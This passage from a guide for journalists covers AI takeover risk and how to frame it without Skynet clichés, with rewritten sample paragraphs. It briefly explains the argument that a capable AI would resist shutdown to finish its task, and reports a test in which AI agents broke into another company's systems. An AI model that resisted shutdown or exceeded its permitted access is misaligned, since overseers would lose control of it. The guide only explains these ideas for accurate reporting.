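Any of these would seriously weaken the core risk claim if it were true of future systems. A critic who argues for one has to give evidence for it, which is harder than making fun of fictional androids but much more useful to readers.

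Critics who mainly object to something else should say so. Someone who thinks legislators should deal with fraud first can argue for that without calling AI takeover science fiction. Someone who only wants to correct a film's mistakes can do it in a sentence, as long as the article doesn't go on to conclude that AI is safe.

### What journalists can do

Readers often see the picture above an article first. One critic quoted by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues compares putting a picture of a robot above a story about language models to putting a picture of a pear above a story about apples. Others complain that such pictures draw attention away from the people who build and run AI systems.

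The evidence that such pictures do much harm is mixed. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a picture and a text conflict, the picture often has more influence, but they found no marked mismatch between the two in the German press. In the American experiment, pictures of Skynet had no significant effect on their own. The best reason to choose a fitting picture is that it is accurate.

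| Story | Poor choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a company's systems | A metal skeleton | A diagram of how the agents reached the internet |
| A researcher resigns over safety | The Skynet logo | The researcher |
| Experts estimate the risk of extinction | A glowing brain | A chart of how much their answers differ |
| Films influence opinions about AI | A data centre | The Terminator |

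Interviewers also frame the discussion through their questions. "Isn't this just *The Terminator*?" invites an argument about the film, whereas "What do you think could happen, and how?" lets the guest choose the scenario. If the guest gives a probability, the interviewer should ask what event it refers to, what date it assumes, and how the guest arrived at it. A critic who mentions Skynet should get an equally demanding question, such as which part of Russell's argument is wrong.

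### A dismissive passage, rewritten

This invented passage might appear in a newspaper column:

> A researcher quits his job and people start warning that Skynet is coming for us. There's no reason to panic. Computers don't hate people, and ChatGPT can't pick up a gun. If a machine ever did turn against us, we'd unplug it. AI doom is science fiction, and serious people should ignore it.

A version that addresses the core risk claim could be just as sceptical:

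> Jacob Coxon has resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with our lives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has explained how a machine more capable than people could be dangerous without hating anyone. If it has a task to finish, it has a reason to stop us from switching it off. I think this danger is easier to prevent than Russell does. AI runs in data centres that people control, and operators who watched it closely could cut the power before it did serious harm. I consider the risk small as long as companies can show that they would notice in time.

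| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Coxon's name and accusation replace "a researcher" and Skynet | Readers can check what he said and whether the column answers it |
| "Calm down" is gone | It gives worried readers no reason to be less worried |
| Russell's argument replaces the remark about hatred | His argument doesn't assume hatred, so denying hatred doesn't answer it |
| ChatGPT and the gun are gone | The claim is about more capable systems, which could do harm through a network |
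| The column now explains how people would pull the plug | This is the writer's best objection, but it works only if people act in time |
| "I consider the risk small" replaces "science fiction" | The writer now makes a claim about probability and states a condition for it |
| The advice to ignore the subject is gone | Companies can't show that they would notice in time if nobody asks them to |

### An alarmist passage, rewritten

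The opposite kind of article might begin like this:

> It has begun. This summer an AI woke up, escaped from its lab and hacked another company, just as Skynet would have done. Experts agree that the machines will soon turn on us. By 2030 we could all be dead.

The rewritten version keeps the warning:

During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet. The agents were far from able to take over the world. But some researchers fear that a future system more capable than people could pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, and that we couldn't stop it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, says he has "zero concerns"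 about extinction.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "It has begun" is gone | It treats one break-in as the start of a takeover |
| "Woke up" is gone | The break-in is no evidence of consciousness, and the danger doesn't depend on it |
| "Broke into", with the date, the companies and the test, replaces "escaped from its lab" | "Escaped" suggests a wish for freedom, and readers can check the details |
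| OpenAI's mistakes appear | Readers learn who was responsible and what could have prevented the break-in |
| Skynet is gone | Skynet resisted a shutdown and started a nuclear war, and the agents did neither |
| A sentence says what the agents could not do | Readers can judge how serious the incident was |
| The core risk claim replaces "the machines will soon turn on us" | The passage now explains what could go wrong, without assuming malice or a date |
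| Hubinger and LeCun replace "experts agree" | Experts disagree, and readers should know it |
| Hubinger's estimate replaces "by 2030 we could all be dead" | "Could" gives no idea how likely it is, and an estimate should come with a name |

Removing "woke up" would probably do little by itself to change readers' opinions, going by Hou and colleagues' results, but it is still worth doing because the phrase is misleading.

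Both rewritten passages are more than twice as long as the originals, and an editor may not have room for them. But the core risk claim fits into one sentence, and so does a serious objection to it, such as the argument that people will notice a dangerous system in time to switch it off.
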